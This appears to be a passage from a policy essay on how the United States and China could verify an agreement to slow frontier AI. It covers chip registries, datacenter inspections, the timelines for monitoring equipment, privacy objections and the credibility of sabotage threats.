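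The UN advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls compute one of the most promising areas for verification. It describes two approaches, controlling the movement of AI hardware and changing the design of the chips. The chip-tracking rules in the American defence bill would help with the first, but Congress wrote them to enforce export controls, and they give China no way to check American chips.

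MIRI's draft says the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist, and proposes starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Plan A puts the chance of its plan, or something like it, at 5–20%. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Public opinion might help. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast. But the poll doesn't show whether they would accept Chinese inspectors in American datacenters in order to slow it down.

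Technical work could begin without a treaty. IFP recommends that the United States build a fully verifiable datacenter, and that DARPA and the National Science Foundation, two US government research funders, set up verification programmes. Panda and McKeon propose an exchange between verification experts, and advise doing the technical work now even if a political opening seems unlikely. A test datacenter could show whether inspectors from two countries get the same count from the same racks, and how much else they learn while counting.

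The two estimates of how long this work would take cover different equipment. Astral Codex Ten reports that Plan A's monitoring equipment could be ready in one to two years. MIRI's draft cites an estimate of two to five years for controls inside the chips that could withstand a capable state, and MIRI knew of no significant progress since that estimate came out in 2024. Inspectors could count chips before either kind of equipment was ready.

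### Would rivals accept the access, and act on the evidence?

The risk of exposing secrets is the most obvious reason to doubt that rivals would accept any of these designs. The draft addresses this risk by varying the method by site. At a military datacenter, inspectors could rely more on automated equipment and spend less time near the chips. That might make governments more willing to sign the treaty, but it would weaken the checks where a government has the most freedom to hide things.

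Citizens may also object. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, one of the most common complaints about Plan A was that it would create a "global panopticon". Critics point out that it would give governments physical access to the traffic of most AI systems, and so potentially to people's private conversations with them. A treaty that covered only the number and location of chips would largely avoid this problem.

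Governments might also get good evidence and refuse to act on it. An official could dismiss 6,000 missing chips as a clerical error to avoid a crisis with a major trading partner. A leader might fear that accusing the other side would end the treaty and restart the race. Opponents of the treaty, by contrast, could present every clerical error as proof of cheating.

Setting the rules beforehand would make both kinds of distortion harder. Besides a limit on unaccounted-for chips, the parties could specify how long a state has to explain a gap above that limit and which inspection follows if it doesn't. Daley suggests that a panel that both sides trust should test methods of cheating in advance and publish how likely inspectors are to catch each one. Officials could then check a claimed loophole against the test results instead of arguing about it from scratch.

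Rules can't force a government to punish a powerful rival, so some writers would rely on sabotage instead. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI* examines the argument that if rivals could always sabotage an attempt to build superintelligence, no country could gain by attempting it alone, and AI would develop on terms that all sides at least tacitly accepted. The article stresses that this depends on how credible the threat is. A government that wanted to sabotage a rival's project would need to know where the chips were, so a registry would make the threat more credible. For the same reason, military planners might oppose giving a rival such a precise list of targets.
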